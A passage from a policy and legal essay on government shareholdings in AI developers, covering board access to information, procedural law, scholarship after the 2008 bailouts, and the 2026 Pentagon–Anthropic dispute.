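But directors have to know what to ask. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and did so a year after the release, but that power had not made it well informed. A government director who attends a meeting every month or two would face the same difficulty, and might need technical staff to understand what the company handed over.

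Directors must generally keep company information confidential, but a director who represents a shareholder can often share it with that shareholder. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director when everyone understands that the director acts as its representative. A Treasury appointee would probably qualify. But the company and the shareholder can agree on tighter limits beforehand. The board can also openly form a committee without the director, or withhold its lawyers' advice from the director once the two are clearly in conflict, as they could easily be in a dispute over a launch.

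Sharing information more widely is harder. Suppose a government director learns that a new training method gives models dangerous skills in biology. A warning would help any other developers using it, but the method is probably a trade secret. Federal law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. A government shareholder with inside information would also have to be careful about selling its shares, since a sale just before bad news could look like insider trading.

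A legislature can give inspectors access to similar information without a seat on the board. American bank examiners read internal loan files, and some work inside the largest banks all year. The government already has more limited access to AI models. According to Scenarica's *The Shareholder's Brake*, an executive order of June 2, 2026 lets it preview the most advanced models for up to 30 days before launch. Officials can test the finished model during a preview, but they learn little about how the company trained it or what worried the staff during development.

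### Inside access without ownership

A developer can also give outsiders access by contract, without giving them shares. Grossman and Hart allow for this by assuming that an audit does not require ownership. An embedded assessor would work inside the company, with access to the systems, records and staff listed in the contract.

The contract would also have to specify what the assessor may publish. A company would probably want to remove trade secrets from a report and read it first. Heavy redactions could leave the public with the assessor's conclusion and little of the evidence for it, and a delay for the company's review could matter a great deal if the assessor found a problem a week before a launch. A government director might be able to read the redacted evidence, but so might an inspector with statutory authority to see it.

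An assessor with technical skill might find problems that a board would miss. If a company's software for detecting misuse of its models had a gap, a specialist could discover it through weeks of testing, but a director would be very unlikely to learn of it from board papers.

Access of this kind would weaken the argument that a government must own an AI company to understand it. But an assessor who can only inspect and report cannot stop a launch, and a company that grants access by agreement could offer less when the agreement ends. A director, by contrast, can vote on what the company does but usually has no right to tell the public why.

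### The government's financial interest

A well-informed owner may still have a reason to let a risky launch go ahead, because a delay could reduce the value of its stake. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5 percent stake is worth $42.6 billion. If a six-month safety hold cut the valuation by 10 percent, the public fund would lose $4.26 billion. Scenarica, an unsigned newsletter that uses the same example, puts the loss at "more than two billion dollars", about half the correct figure. With the 50 percent stake in the Sanders bill, the loss would be $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American.

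Scenarica argues that this would change decisions gradually. A fund manager whose job is to earn returns could rightly point out what a hold costs. Officials might still stop an obviously dangerous model, but over a hundred closer decisions they would increasingly favour approval. The newsletter contrasts AI with banking and oil, where it claims that the regulator and the owner both want a healthy company. This overstates the difference, because a regulator who shuts a leaking oil well also costs its owner money. Still, a safety hold on a new model delays the product that investors are most excited about, so the conflict would come up often. According to Quartz, Warren also expects a government with a stake to go easier on safety rules.

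The 10 percent fall is an assumption, and the loss exists only on paper. If the model launches six months late and the valuation recovers, a fund that kept its shares has lost little. It would lose more if a rival took OpenAI's customers during the delay.

The government also has a financial interest in AI companies it doesn't own, because it taxes them. The 21 percent federal corporate tax takes $21 of every $100 of taxable profit. A 5 percent owner has a claim on $3.95 of the remaining $79, so the stake adds less than a fifth to the government's existing interest. A 50 percent owner's claim would be $39.50, almost twice the tax. Scenarica prefers taxation because a government that taxes AI companies "can still afford to say no", but tax revenue also falls when a launch is late. The better argument against a small stake is that particular officials would have to account for its value. A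 fund manager would have to explain a $4.26 billion loss, while nobody at the Treasury has to explain why one company's tax bill fell.

Supporters of public ownership can reply that the public also suffers the harm an unsafe model causes. Suppose the model has a 1 percent chance of enabling an attack that does $1 trillion of damage and bankrupts the company. A private investor with 5 percent of the company can lose at most its $42.6 billion stake, so its expected loss from launching is 1 percent of that, or $426 million. The hold costs the same investor $4.26 billion on paper, so launching is the better choice. A government with the same stake that also counts the expected damage to its citizens would add 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, to the expected loss from launching, and should prefer the hold. The answer could change if it also counted the $81 billion that the other shareholders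 lose on paper from the hold, but it would still be weighing harms that the private investor can ignore.

Officials may not make this calculation honestly, because the fall in the fund's value would appear in its next report, while the attack might never happen, or might happen under another administration. A mandate can help by requiring the fund's directors to put safety ahead of returns, although the Sanders bill lists public safety and financial solvency without ranking them. A government could also keep the fund's managers out of safety decisions.

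State companies do not have an encouraging record on this kind of harm. Perotti observes that state companies in Eastern Europe did not visibly handle pollution better than private ones, even though the public that nominally owned them breathed the polluted air. Most of that pollution dates from communist rule, when voters could not remove the governments responsible, so this example may be better evidence about unaccountable governments than about public ownership.

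The conflict could also affect companies that the government doesn't own. Pargendler (2012), in *State Ownership and Corporate Governance*, studied the United States, Brazil, China and continental Europe and found that when a state is a controlling shareholder, its interests can shape general company law at the expense of outside investors. Her subject was investor protection, but the state's interests as a shareholder could shape safety rules too. If the Treasury owned part of OpenAI but none of a new competitor, it would gain from a strict rule that only the competitor found hard to meet. Altman's plan for every leading developer to give up the same share would remove favoritism among those developers, but not favoritism toward them over other companies. Pargendler also cautions against treating the state as a single actor, since agencies with different interests can restrain one another.

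### How well publicly owned facilities obey the rules

In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), Konisky and Teodoro tested whether public owners follow safety rules better than private ones. They compared public and private facilities that do similar work under the same American environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants, 11 percent of them government-owned, and 1,009 hospitals, 18 percent of them government-owned. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, about 89 percent of them government-owned.

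A simple comparison could mislead, because public hospitals may serve poorer areas or use older equipment. Konisky and Teodoro therefore used regressions to separate the effect of ownership from that of other factors, including a facility's size, its recent violations and penalties, local poverty, income and unemployment, and the state and year. For enforcement, they looked only at facilities that had broken the rules.

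| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Broke clean air rules in a given year | 9 percent more likely |
| Became a high-priority violator of clean air rules | 20 percent more likely |
| Broke drinking water health standards | 14 percent more violations |
| Broke rules on testing and reporting water quality | 29 percent more violations |
| Received any penalty for a clean air violation | 1 percent less likely, not statistically significant |
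| Received a fine for a clean air violation | 20 percent less likely |
| Faced formal action for a drinking water violation | 3 percent less likely, not statistically significant |

The clean air differences are small, about one percentage point each, because most facilities obeyed the law. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean air sample to every type of large facility, public ones still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The largest gap in violations was in testing and reporting. The researchers consider this a better measure of management than the health standards, because a utility's own staff are responsible for missed samples, while a health violation can result from a dirty river.

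They attribute the results to politics. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade elected officials to raise rates. Fines are also less useful against a public body, because the public ends up paying them, and a regulator can hardly threaten to close a city's only water supply. Public bodies can also appeal to politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of fights over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then obtained a legislative exemption.

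Only part of this applies to AI companies. Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments that owned them outright. An AI company in which the federal government held 5 percent would still raise money from private investors and compete for customers, so it would mostly avoid the problem of getting officials to pay for compliance. But a regulator might still hesitate to fine a company whose losses fall partly on the Treasury, and the company could ask its friends in government for an exemption. Both problems would be worse with a 50 percent stake. The study also measured how well public bodies obey a regulator's rules, not how willingly a government owner intervenes on its own initiative, so it is better evidence for keeping an independent regulator than for or against an owner's safety hold.

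Konisky suggested remedies other than selling public facilities, namely stronger incentives and more help with compliance, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Other research is more favorable to public owners. Earnhart and Jacobson's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* compared public and private facilities that discharge treated water. Government-owned facilities responded more strongly to regulators than private ones did in most of the results, and those outside the municipal systems had fewer violations. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that something other than money may motivate the managers. If the managers of a publicly owned AI company were similar, a regulator's warning might work on them even where a fine would not.

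## Which procedural duties fall away when a government acts as a shareholder?

When the government decides to stop an AI model it has learned is dangerous, the procedures it must follow depend on whether it acts as a regulator or as a shareholder. An agency that issues a rule or an order must follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. A shareholder mainly follows company law, whose procedures exist for the benefit of other shareholders.

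The table assumes that Congress has given an agency power over model releases and that the government holds a majority of the votes in an ordinary Delaware company. Shareholders normally cannot order a company to postpone a launch, so the vote in the last column replaces the directors, and the new directors postpone it. Sections 553 to 706 are in the APA, and sections 222 to 228 are in Delaware's corporation statute.

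| | General rule | Individual order | Shareholder vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Publication of the proposal, then normally 30 days before the final rule takes effect (§ 553(b), (d)) | Notice of the issues before a formal hearing (§ 554(b)); otherwise whatever due process requires | To shareholders only: at least 10 days before a meeting (§ 222), or promptly after a written consent (§ 228) |
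| Reasons | A statement of the rule's basis and purpose (§ 553(c)) | Findings after a formal hearing (§ 557(c)); brief grounds for refusing an application (§ 555(e)) | None |
| Participation | Written comments from anyone (§ 553(c)) | Evidence and argument from the parties at a formal hearing (§§ 554(c), 556(d)); otherwise whatever due process requires | Shareholders, if there is a meeting |
| Review | A federal court can set the rule aside (§§ 702, 706) | A federal court can set the order aside (§§ 702, 706) | The Court of Chancery can decide whether the vote was valid (§ 225); federal review of the government's decision is doubtful |

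Issuing a general rule carries the most procedural duties. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, requires an agency to publish the legal authority for a proposed rule, along with its terms or a description of the issues. The agency can skip this step for "good cause", for example because delay would be dangerous, but it must then publish that finding with a brief statement of reasons. An agency that issued an emergency rule against a dangerous model would therefore still have to explain publicly why it hadn't consulted the public first.

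An agency can issue an individual order with much less procedure. According to *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, the APA requires a trial-type hearing only when another statute calls for a decision "on the record". The APA prescribes "virtually no procedures" for other orders, which are by far the most common kind of government action.

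Due process fills part of this gap. In 2014 a federal appeals court considered a presidential order that made Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. According to *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, the court held that the government must at least inform an affected party of the decision, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

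An agency order and a shareholder vote therefore differ less on notice and participation than critics of ownership tend to imply, and the people who use a model might get no advance notice of either. They differ more in authority and review. Section 558 allows an agency to issue an order only within the powers Congress has given it, so every order must rest on a statute, and the company can ask a court whether the statute authorizes the order.

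A government needs legal authority to acquire shares, but it doesn't need a new statute each time it votes them. Tierney (2025), in *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, points out that Congress never explicitly authorized the Intel purchase, and that Intel warned investors that a court might declare the deal void. If the purchase stands, the Commerce Department can keep voting the shares as long as it holds them.

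### Why a vote is hard to challenge under the APA

The APA defines an agency broadly, as "each authority of the Government of the United States" apart from Congress, the courts and a few others. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the commission in the Sanders bill would all qualify. It is less clear whether their votes as shareholders count as agency action. Section 551 limits that term to rules, orders, licenses, sanctions and grants of relief, the equivalent or denial of any of these, and failures to act.

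A veto under a golden share has the best chance of qualifying as a sanction. A sanction includes any "prohibition" that affects the freedom of a person, and a corporation counts as a person. A written refusal to let a company launch its model looks very much like such a prohibition. The government would reply that the company's own charter created the restriction, and that any other holder of the share could have exercised the same veto.

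An ordinary shareholder vote is a worse fit. The government elects directors, who then meet and postpone the launch. Only the postponement affects the model, and the board of a private company is not an agency. Courts also normally review only final agency action. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a final action must complete the agency's decision-making and either determine rights or have legal consequences. The election has legal consequences for who sits on the board, but none directly for the launch.

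A phone call from a government shareholder to a company has no legal consequences, even if the company changes a launch date that afternoon. Kahan and Rock (2010), in *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, observed that friendly advice to a chief executive carries "an entirely different weight" when the government owns 30 to 80 percent of the company. They also thought that ownership makes interference politically easier, because fewer people notice it. Verret (2010) blamed the weakness of administrative law after the 2008 bailouts partly on exemptions in the bailout statute, but more on the often implicit nature of the government's power. Congress can repeal an exemption, but it would have more trouble writing a statute that covers hints.

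Even when a court can review the government's vote as a shareholder, someone has to challenge it. A company that receives an emergency order can sue the agency immediately. But if the government has just replaced the company's board, the new directors are unlikely to sue the shareholder that elected them. A minority investor might sue, but would have to persuade the court to hear a complaint about harm done mainly to the company. If the investor won, the court could set aside the vote, but it would be very unlikely to order the company to launch a model.

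The government can also invoke section 701, which rules out court review of decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion. Under the Sanders bill, it could argue that courts have no standard for judging how the commission weighed its five unranked goals. A mandate that put safety first would give judges a clearer standard.

### The exemption for public property

Suppose the Treasury announced that it would use its votes to stop any model that failed a certain biology test. This looks like a rule, because it sets policy for the future. But section 553 exempts matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts" from rulemaking procedures. Government shares are public property, and a veto agreement is a contract. The Treasury could therefore argue that it may adopt the policy without publishing a draft or considering public comments.

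This argument might fail. According to ACUS, courts have read the APA's exemptions narrowly and accepted them only reluctantly. A company could argue that the policy is really about the safety of AI models, and that the Treasury's shares are just the means of enforcing it. Even if the exemption applies, it removes only the duties in section 553, so judicial review and the requirement that sanctions have a legal basis remain.

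Many agencies use notice and comment even where they don't have to. Congress encouraged this when it passed the APA, and ACUS has called for a narrower exemption. But agencies can easily withdraw voluntary procedures. The federal health department promised in 1971 to take comments on exempt rules about grants and benefits, then dropped the promise in 2025.

### The government's immunity as a shareholder

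Kahan and Rock examined what happens when investors sue the government as they would any other controlling shareholder. In their example, the Treasury owns 60 percent of a car-loan company and 80 percent of a carmaker, and it presses the loan company to lend cheaply to the carmaker and its customers. A private owner who did this would have to show a Delaware court that the deal was fair to the loan company's other shareholders.

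The Treasury has sovereign immunity, so nobody can sue it unless Congress consents. Congress has done so in three main statutes. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over wrongful injury, but a breach of a shareholder's duty of loyalty may not qualify as such an injury, and the statute excludes discretionary decisions. The Tucker Act allows certain money claims but creates no rights of its own, so the investors would need to rely on a contract or another law. The APA allows a court to block or undo agency action but not to award damages. Kahan and Rock thought that the investors had plausible arguments under each statute but uncertain prospects, and that no sensible lawyer would take the injury claim for a share of the winnings.

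The same conflict could arise in AI. If the government owned 60 percent of one developer and 80 percent of its rival, every $100 of profit that moved from the first to the second would leave the government $20 better off. A safety hold on the first developer's model could move a lot of profit to the rival. Investors might suspect that the hold had little to do with safety, but they would have trouble getting a court to examine it.

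Congress can also close off review of actions that the APA would otherwise cover. In the D.C. Circuit's *Perry Capital LLC v. Mnuchin* (2017), stockholders of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac challenged a change to the Treasury's stock agreement. The change replaced a fixed 10 percent dividend with quarterly payments roughly equal to the companies' entire net worth. Although this was a written decision by identifiable federal agencies, the court threw out the APA claims because the statute behind the rescue strictly limited judicial review.

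Golden shares have a similar weakness when they come from a national security review. The government got its share in US Steel through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign purchases of American companies. The agreement is confidential, and courts may not review the president's finding that a purchase threatens national security. They can review the agreement's terms, but according to *Tools of Statecraft* they would have to judge those terms against the executive branch's definition of the threat.

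*Tools of Statecraft* concludes that the government probably satisfied due process when it acquired its share in US Steel, because nothing suggests otherwise. That absence is weak evidence because the proceeding was confidential, and the conclusion covers only the acquisition. No court has decided whether US Steel is entitled to see evidence and reply each time the government uses its veto.

### Open meetings and public records

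Some general laws on openness would apply to the Sanders commission even though the bill does not mention them. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires some agencies to open their meetings to the public. According to ACUS's *Government in the Sunshine Act*, the law covers about 50 agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission. It applies to agencies led by a group whose members are mostly appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The Sanders commission would have seven such members.

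The commission would normally have to announce its meetings a week ahead, but it could give less notice for urgent business. It could also close a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified information, and a discussion of how a model helps with making pathogens would probably involve both. The public might then learn that the commission had met about OpenAI but not what anyone had said. The commission would still have to keep a record of the closed meeting, which could matter in a later investigation.

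A different structure could avoid the Sunshine Act. The U.S. Code's *Open meetings* covers an agency only if the president appoints most of the members of its governing body "to such position". In 1981 the D.C. Circuit held that the board overseeing Chrysler's federal loan guarantees fell outside this definition because its members served by virtue of other offices, such as Treasury secretary. Judge Childs applied the same reading in 2023 to the International Development Finance Corporation, a federal body that invests abroad. So a committee of cabinet secretaries running a sovereign wealth fund could meet in private. The Act does not cover the Intel stake either, since a single secretary heads the Commerce Department.

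The Sunshine Act would also not apply to the directors whom the commission places on company boards. The president does not appoint them, the Senate does not confirm them, and a company's board does not head a federal agency. The commission could therefore choose a director for OpenAI in an open meeting, and that director could then vote in a closed board meeting to stop a launch.

Access to records follows a similar pattern. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, so a journalist could ask for the commission's instructions to its directors, but the commission could withhold trade secrets, confidential business information and many internal deliberations. Board papers that stay with the company are even harder to get. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit held that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's records of political donations were not agency records because nobody at the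 federal agency running the two companies had read or used them, even though the agency had the legal right to see them.

The Freedom of Information Act covers "government controlled" corporations, and a requester could argue that an AI company with a government majority is one. That argument would be hard to win, because courts have generally looked for closer federal control than a large shareholding. A director's written report to the commission would be easier to request, which gives the director a reason to report by phone instead.

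### What scholars concluded after the bailouts

Most of the scholarship on this problem grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, when the US government became the largest shareholder in several of the country's biggest companies. *We the Shareholders* (Michaels, 2020) gives the fullest account of why officials like ownership, comparing it with the government's other tools. Comments and lawsuits slow rulemaking, and deciding policy case by case in agency hearings can be slower still. Hiring a contractor requires drafting terms, comparing bids and checking the work. A controlling shareholder can skip most of this, and Michaels writes that such interventions may sometimes enjoy "the procedural equivalent of a duty-free zone". The government used its stakes in the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors to impose changes that could have taken years by regulation.

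Michaels thinks some commercial activity by government is still subject to procedure. Detailed rules govern federal purchasing and the Postal Service. Legislators and judges could take away most of the government shareholder's freedom from procedure once they noticed how officials were using it.

A regulated company can respond to the government by lobbying and suing, but in Michaels's account the managers of an owned company become the government's agents, and company law essentially compels them to follow orders. *Tools of Statecraft* describes the golden share in similar terms but presents this as a benefit, because the share's veto makes a company put the national interest first.

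Both accounts go too far as statements of Delaware law. Kahan and Rock cite the settled rule that directors owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, whoever elected them. A director who knowingly sacrificed the company to please the Treasury could be personally liable. Michaels is closer to the truth in practice, because a director who insists on this rule may soon be replaced.

Shahabian (2011), in *The Government as Shareholder and Political Risk*, argued that neither administrative law nor corporate law restrained the government as a shareholder during the crisis. Michaels focuses mainly on the escape from public law, but Shahabian gives equal weight to the failure of private law. The government had great informal influence over companies like Citigroup, and the bailout statute left investors without judicial review. Investors therefore could not tell whether the government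 would use its shares for political ends, an uncertainty Shahabian calls political risk.

Kahan and Rock (2011) compared the protections that investors lost with those that federal law supplied, and found that federal provisions had "largely displaced, but hardly replaced" Delaware's restrictions on controlling shareholders. *Treasury Inc*, by Verret, reached a similar view and added that federal securities law also exempts the government. An ordinary investor who buys more than 5 percent of a listed company to influence it must publicly disclose its plans, but the Treasury apparently would not have to.

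These scholars disagree more about the remedy than about the problem. Shahabian wanted courts to review the government's conduct as a shareholder. Kahan and Rock had little faith in judicial review, or in the legal structures governments had set up in advance, such as non-voting stock, independent directors and trusts. They saw a choice between inventing new forms of accountability and selling the shares quickly. Verret wanted a waiver of the government's immunity and trusts with a duty to maximize long-term value.

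*The Government Shareholder* (Templin, 2010) relied less on courts and more on institutional norms, the formal and informal rules that constrain people and firms in an economy. Templin proposed an independent authority that would manage the investments as a prudent investor, seeking the best return. Ethical walls would separate it from the agencies that regulate the same companies.

Most of these remedies would defeat the purpose of a safety stake. A trustee with a duty to maximize value could not easily approve a hold that cost the company billions. Templin's ethical walls would keep a regulator's warning about a dangerous model from reaching the people who cast the votes, and a quick sale would end the government's control. Templin does allow for "social investments", which a government should judge by how far they achieve a social goal. But then the managers would have to show how much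 danger a hold had averted, which company accounts don't measure.

The bailouts also differ from the AI proposals. Congress wrote the 2008 statute in a panic and deliberately limited the courts' role, but it could choose differently for an AI fund. It also supervised the bailouts more closely than it has supervised recent stakes. Strada lists an oversight board, a congressional panel that reported every 30 days, audits by the Government Accountability Office and a special inspector general. None of these could set aside a vote, but they forced the Treasury to explain its actions, and the Intel deal created no equivalents.

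### Whom company law protects

Defenders of ownership can reply that company law has its own procedures. Directors must inform themselves before deciding, and minutes record what they did. A listed company must disclose major events and may not mislead investors about a delayed product. Any director can demand the test results and argue against a hold, which is more of a hearing than many agency orders provide.

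*Tools of Statecraft* makes a related point about golden shares. A traditional national security agreement sets fixed restrictions, while a government with a golden share can listen to the company and decide not to use its veto. This gives the company a chance to participate that may be more useful to it than a comment period, but nobody else takes part.

Under company law, courts also scrutinize conflicts of interest. When a controlling shareholder does business with its own company, Delaware courts have traditionally applied a test called entire fairness, which examines both the price and how the two sides reached it. Kahan and Rock thought this test was the investors' best hope. The investors could sue the directors, who lack the Treasury's immunity, and ask the court to block the deal. Delaware loosened the test in 2025, and approval by an independent committee now protects most such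 deals.

A safety hold would often escape this test anyway, because the company sells nothing to the government and every shareholder loses in proportion to its stake. A court would then normally defer to the board's business judgment. The directors would still have to act in good faith, which at an ordinary company means acting for the company's benefit. They could therefore defend a hold more easily by citing the thousands of lawsuits the model could bring than the thousands of strangers it could kill. The board may record the lawsuits as its reason in the minutes, even if it was worried about the deaths.

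Kahan and Rock doubted that Delaware's courts should take on these cases. They advised the courts to avoid a confrontation with the federal government by using a procedural rule about parties who cannot be brought into a lawsuit. The judges who know most about protecting investors might therefore decline to protect them when the federal government is the controlling shareholder.

Even if the courts heard these cases, they would protect only people with a financial claim on the company. Suppose a hospital chain has spent a year preparing to use a model that the board then postpones. In a rulemaking, the hospital chain could explain how the delay would affect its patients, and the agency would have to respond if the point was important. As a customer, it has only the rights in its contract. Similarly, a rival developer could tell an agency that a proposed biology test was badly designed, but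 it has no right to address a competitor's board. Employees who own stock have some protection as investors, but a contractor who loses work because of the delay has none.

People who want a hold also lose procedural rights when the government acts as a shareholder. Section 553 lets any interested person petition an agency for a new rule, section 555 requires prompt notice if the agency refuses, and the APA's definition of agency action includes a failure to act. A group of biologists who thought a model was dangerous could use these provisions to get an answer from a regulator and perhaps challenge a refusal in court. They could also write to a government shareholder, but it would not have to reply.

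The Sanders bill would give the fund's directors immunity, which would weaken the investors' protections without extending them to anyone else. The immunity would at least let the directors give the real reason for a hold, because they would no longer need to present a danger to the public as a danger to the company.

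## When is procedure worth the delay it causes?

A government shareholder can skip most of what a regulator must do: give notice, explain its reasons, let affected people participate and submit to review. How much the public loses depends on what these steps achieve. Procedure can catch errors, because a company often knows something that officials don't. It can restrain favoritism and retaliation, because officials who must defend their reasons before a judge find it harder to help a friend or punish a critic. It treats the people affected with respect, whether or not they change the result. It may also make those who lose more willing to accept the decision.

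Procedure can correct mistakes, expose favoritism, and give affected people a hearing, but a single step rarely does all three. If officials hold back a model because they misread a test score, a phone call to the company's engineers could clear up the mistake in an hour, without a judge or public comments. The call would not stop an official who was exaggerating the danger to help a rival developer, because that official would already know the true score. Written reasons and an independent reviewer might expose the favoritism. A hospital chain that had planned to use the model could not help with either problem, but its managers might still resent a decision that ignored their patients.

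### Does fair treatment win acceptance?

Acceptance has practical value in AI safety because officials rely on a developer's staff to run tests and report problems. The best-known evidence that fair procedures produce acceptance comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), his team interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. The interviewers asked how often people broke six everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. They also asked whether people expected to be caught and whether they thought the police and courts deserved obedience.

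People who thought the authorities deserved obedience reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler allowed for their fear of punishment and their own moral views. Among people who dealt with the police or a court between the first and second interviews, those who felt that officials had treated them fairly came away with more respect for the authorities. Whether they had won or lost made little difference once Tyler took fairness into account. People judged fairness by things like whether officials were honest, let them state their case and seemed to be trying to be fair.

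These are correlations between people's own reports, so the cause could run the other way. Someone who already trusts the police may see the same traffic stop as fairer. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that research had not established that fairer treatment makes people obey the law. Experiments have given mixed results. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland to normal practice or to a script that explained the test and asked for drivers' views. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar experiment in Scotland, it left drivers less satisfied with the officers.

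Procedure may also matter less to people with strong moral convictions. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans in 2000 about Elián González, a Cuban boy whom federal agents seized from relatives in Miami and who was later allowed to return to Cuba with his father. People who saw the case as a moral question judged the fairness of the outcome mainly by whether they had wanted it, and their earlier opinion of the procedures had little effect. Many people in AI hold such convictions, so someone who thinks a model could kill thousands may not accept its launch just because the hearing was fair.

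In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target and varied whether and when they could comment on it. Students thought the process fairest when they could speak before the researchers chose the target. But those who could speak only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, still rated it fairer than those who could not speak at all. A hearing after a safety hold might therefore win some acceptance, though a company losing millions of dollars a day will care more about the result than the students did about their target.

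### The case against more procedure

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued that lawyers have far too much faith in procedure. He wanted them to consider the drawbacks of each added step instead of assuming that it makes government more legitimate, but he did not want to abolish procedure.

Bagley's main complaint is that procedure favors inaction. A court can readily strike down an agency's rule but can seldom force the agency to issue one, so an agency takes little legal risk by doing nothing. In 2007 the Supreme Court set aside the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency then had to reconsider Massachusetts's request, but it had no deadline, and the Bush administration delayed until it left office.

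Procedures that are open to everyone can also favor the rich. Writing detailed comments on a draft rule takes money, time and expertise, and businesses tend to have more of all three than patients or neighbors. Bagley points out that Republicans who want fewer regulations have proposed more procedure as a way to get them. Their Regulatory Accountability Act would have required oral hearings with cross-examination for the most important rules. Their support for such steps suggests that extra procedure does not reliably strengthen agencies.

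Bagley argues that an agency earns legitimacy partly by doing its job. People may think less of an agency that spends years on hearings while a danger persists. Lawyers who keep warning that agencies are barely legitimate may also add to the distrust they want procedure to cure. Removing a legal procedure still leaves other checks, because Congress and the president can restrain an agency, and agencies adopt procedures of their own.

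How far this applies to AI depends on whether the law lets a developer release a model while the procedure is under way. If a developer may launch unless the government stops it, 60 days of hearings benefit the developer, which can sell the model in the meantime. If the developer needed a license first, the same hearings would keep the model off the market, and the developer would be the one objecting to the delay.

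Bagley's article has been influential. "Abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jennifer Pahlka, who want government to build more and faster, have taken up its argument, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Even in the published response, *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, Kovacs mostly agrees with Bagley and predicts that his article will become a classic.

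The better replies to Bagley come from scholars who were not answering him. Lisa Schultz Bressman, whom Bagley quotes as an opponent, argued in 2003 that letting agencies make policy through informal guidance is efficient in particular cases but sacrifices too much legitimacy overall. Jon Michaels, who later described how government shareholders escape procedure, wanted strict procedural rules and courts that enforce them. In *Law and Leviathan* (2020), Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule defended a more modest set of duties, such as requiring agencies to follow their own rules and not punish people retroactively. They thought these duties make it safer to give agencies broad powers, which answers Bagley's worry about weak government better than Bressman's argument does.

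Bagley's argument is also stronger for general rules, such as clean-air standards, where delay prolongs everyone's exposure to pollution, than for orders against a single company, which an official may rush out in revenge. Bagley knew in 2019 that liberals were relying on administrative law to resist the Trump administration, but he replied that "President Trump is temporary; administrative law is not." Trump returned to office in 2025, and a year later his administration's treatment of Anthropic tested how well procedure protects against retaliation.

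### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those two as well, and it refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate government systems.

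Hegseth invoked two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it the hearing that due process requires.

The government based its whole case on a four-page memo that officials wrote after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. They warned in it that Anthropic could shut Claude down or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Two Anthropic executives explained that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government's lawyers offered no contrary evidence and stopped relying on the claim. Lin concluded that Anthropic could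 easily have corrected the mistake if anyone had asked beforehand.

Correcting the mistake also helped expose the motive. Without the technical claim, the government's remaining reason was its distrust of Anthropic, which the memo linked to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Other evidence made a real fear of sabotage hard to believe. Shortly before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, saying it was essential to national security. Afterwards, the Pentagon kept negotiating for a contract.

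If the government had controlled Anthropic's board, it could have avoided this scrutiny. The board could have voted to drop the two restrictions without any official having to write a memo that a judge could compare with the evidence. Lin was able to review even Hegseth's online announcement as a final agency action because it took effect immediately and left no doubt about his position. A private instruction to a director would give a court much less to examine.

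Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation abroad, so the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work when needed. Katsas found no retaliation, because in his view the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more AI regulation.

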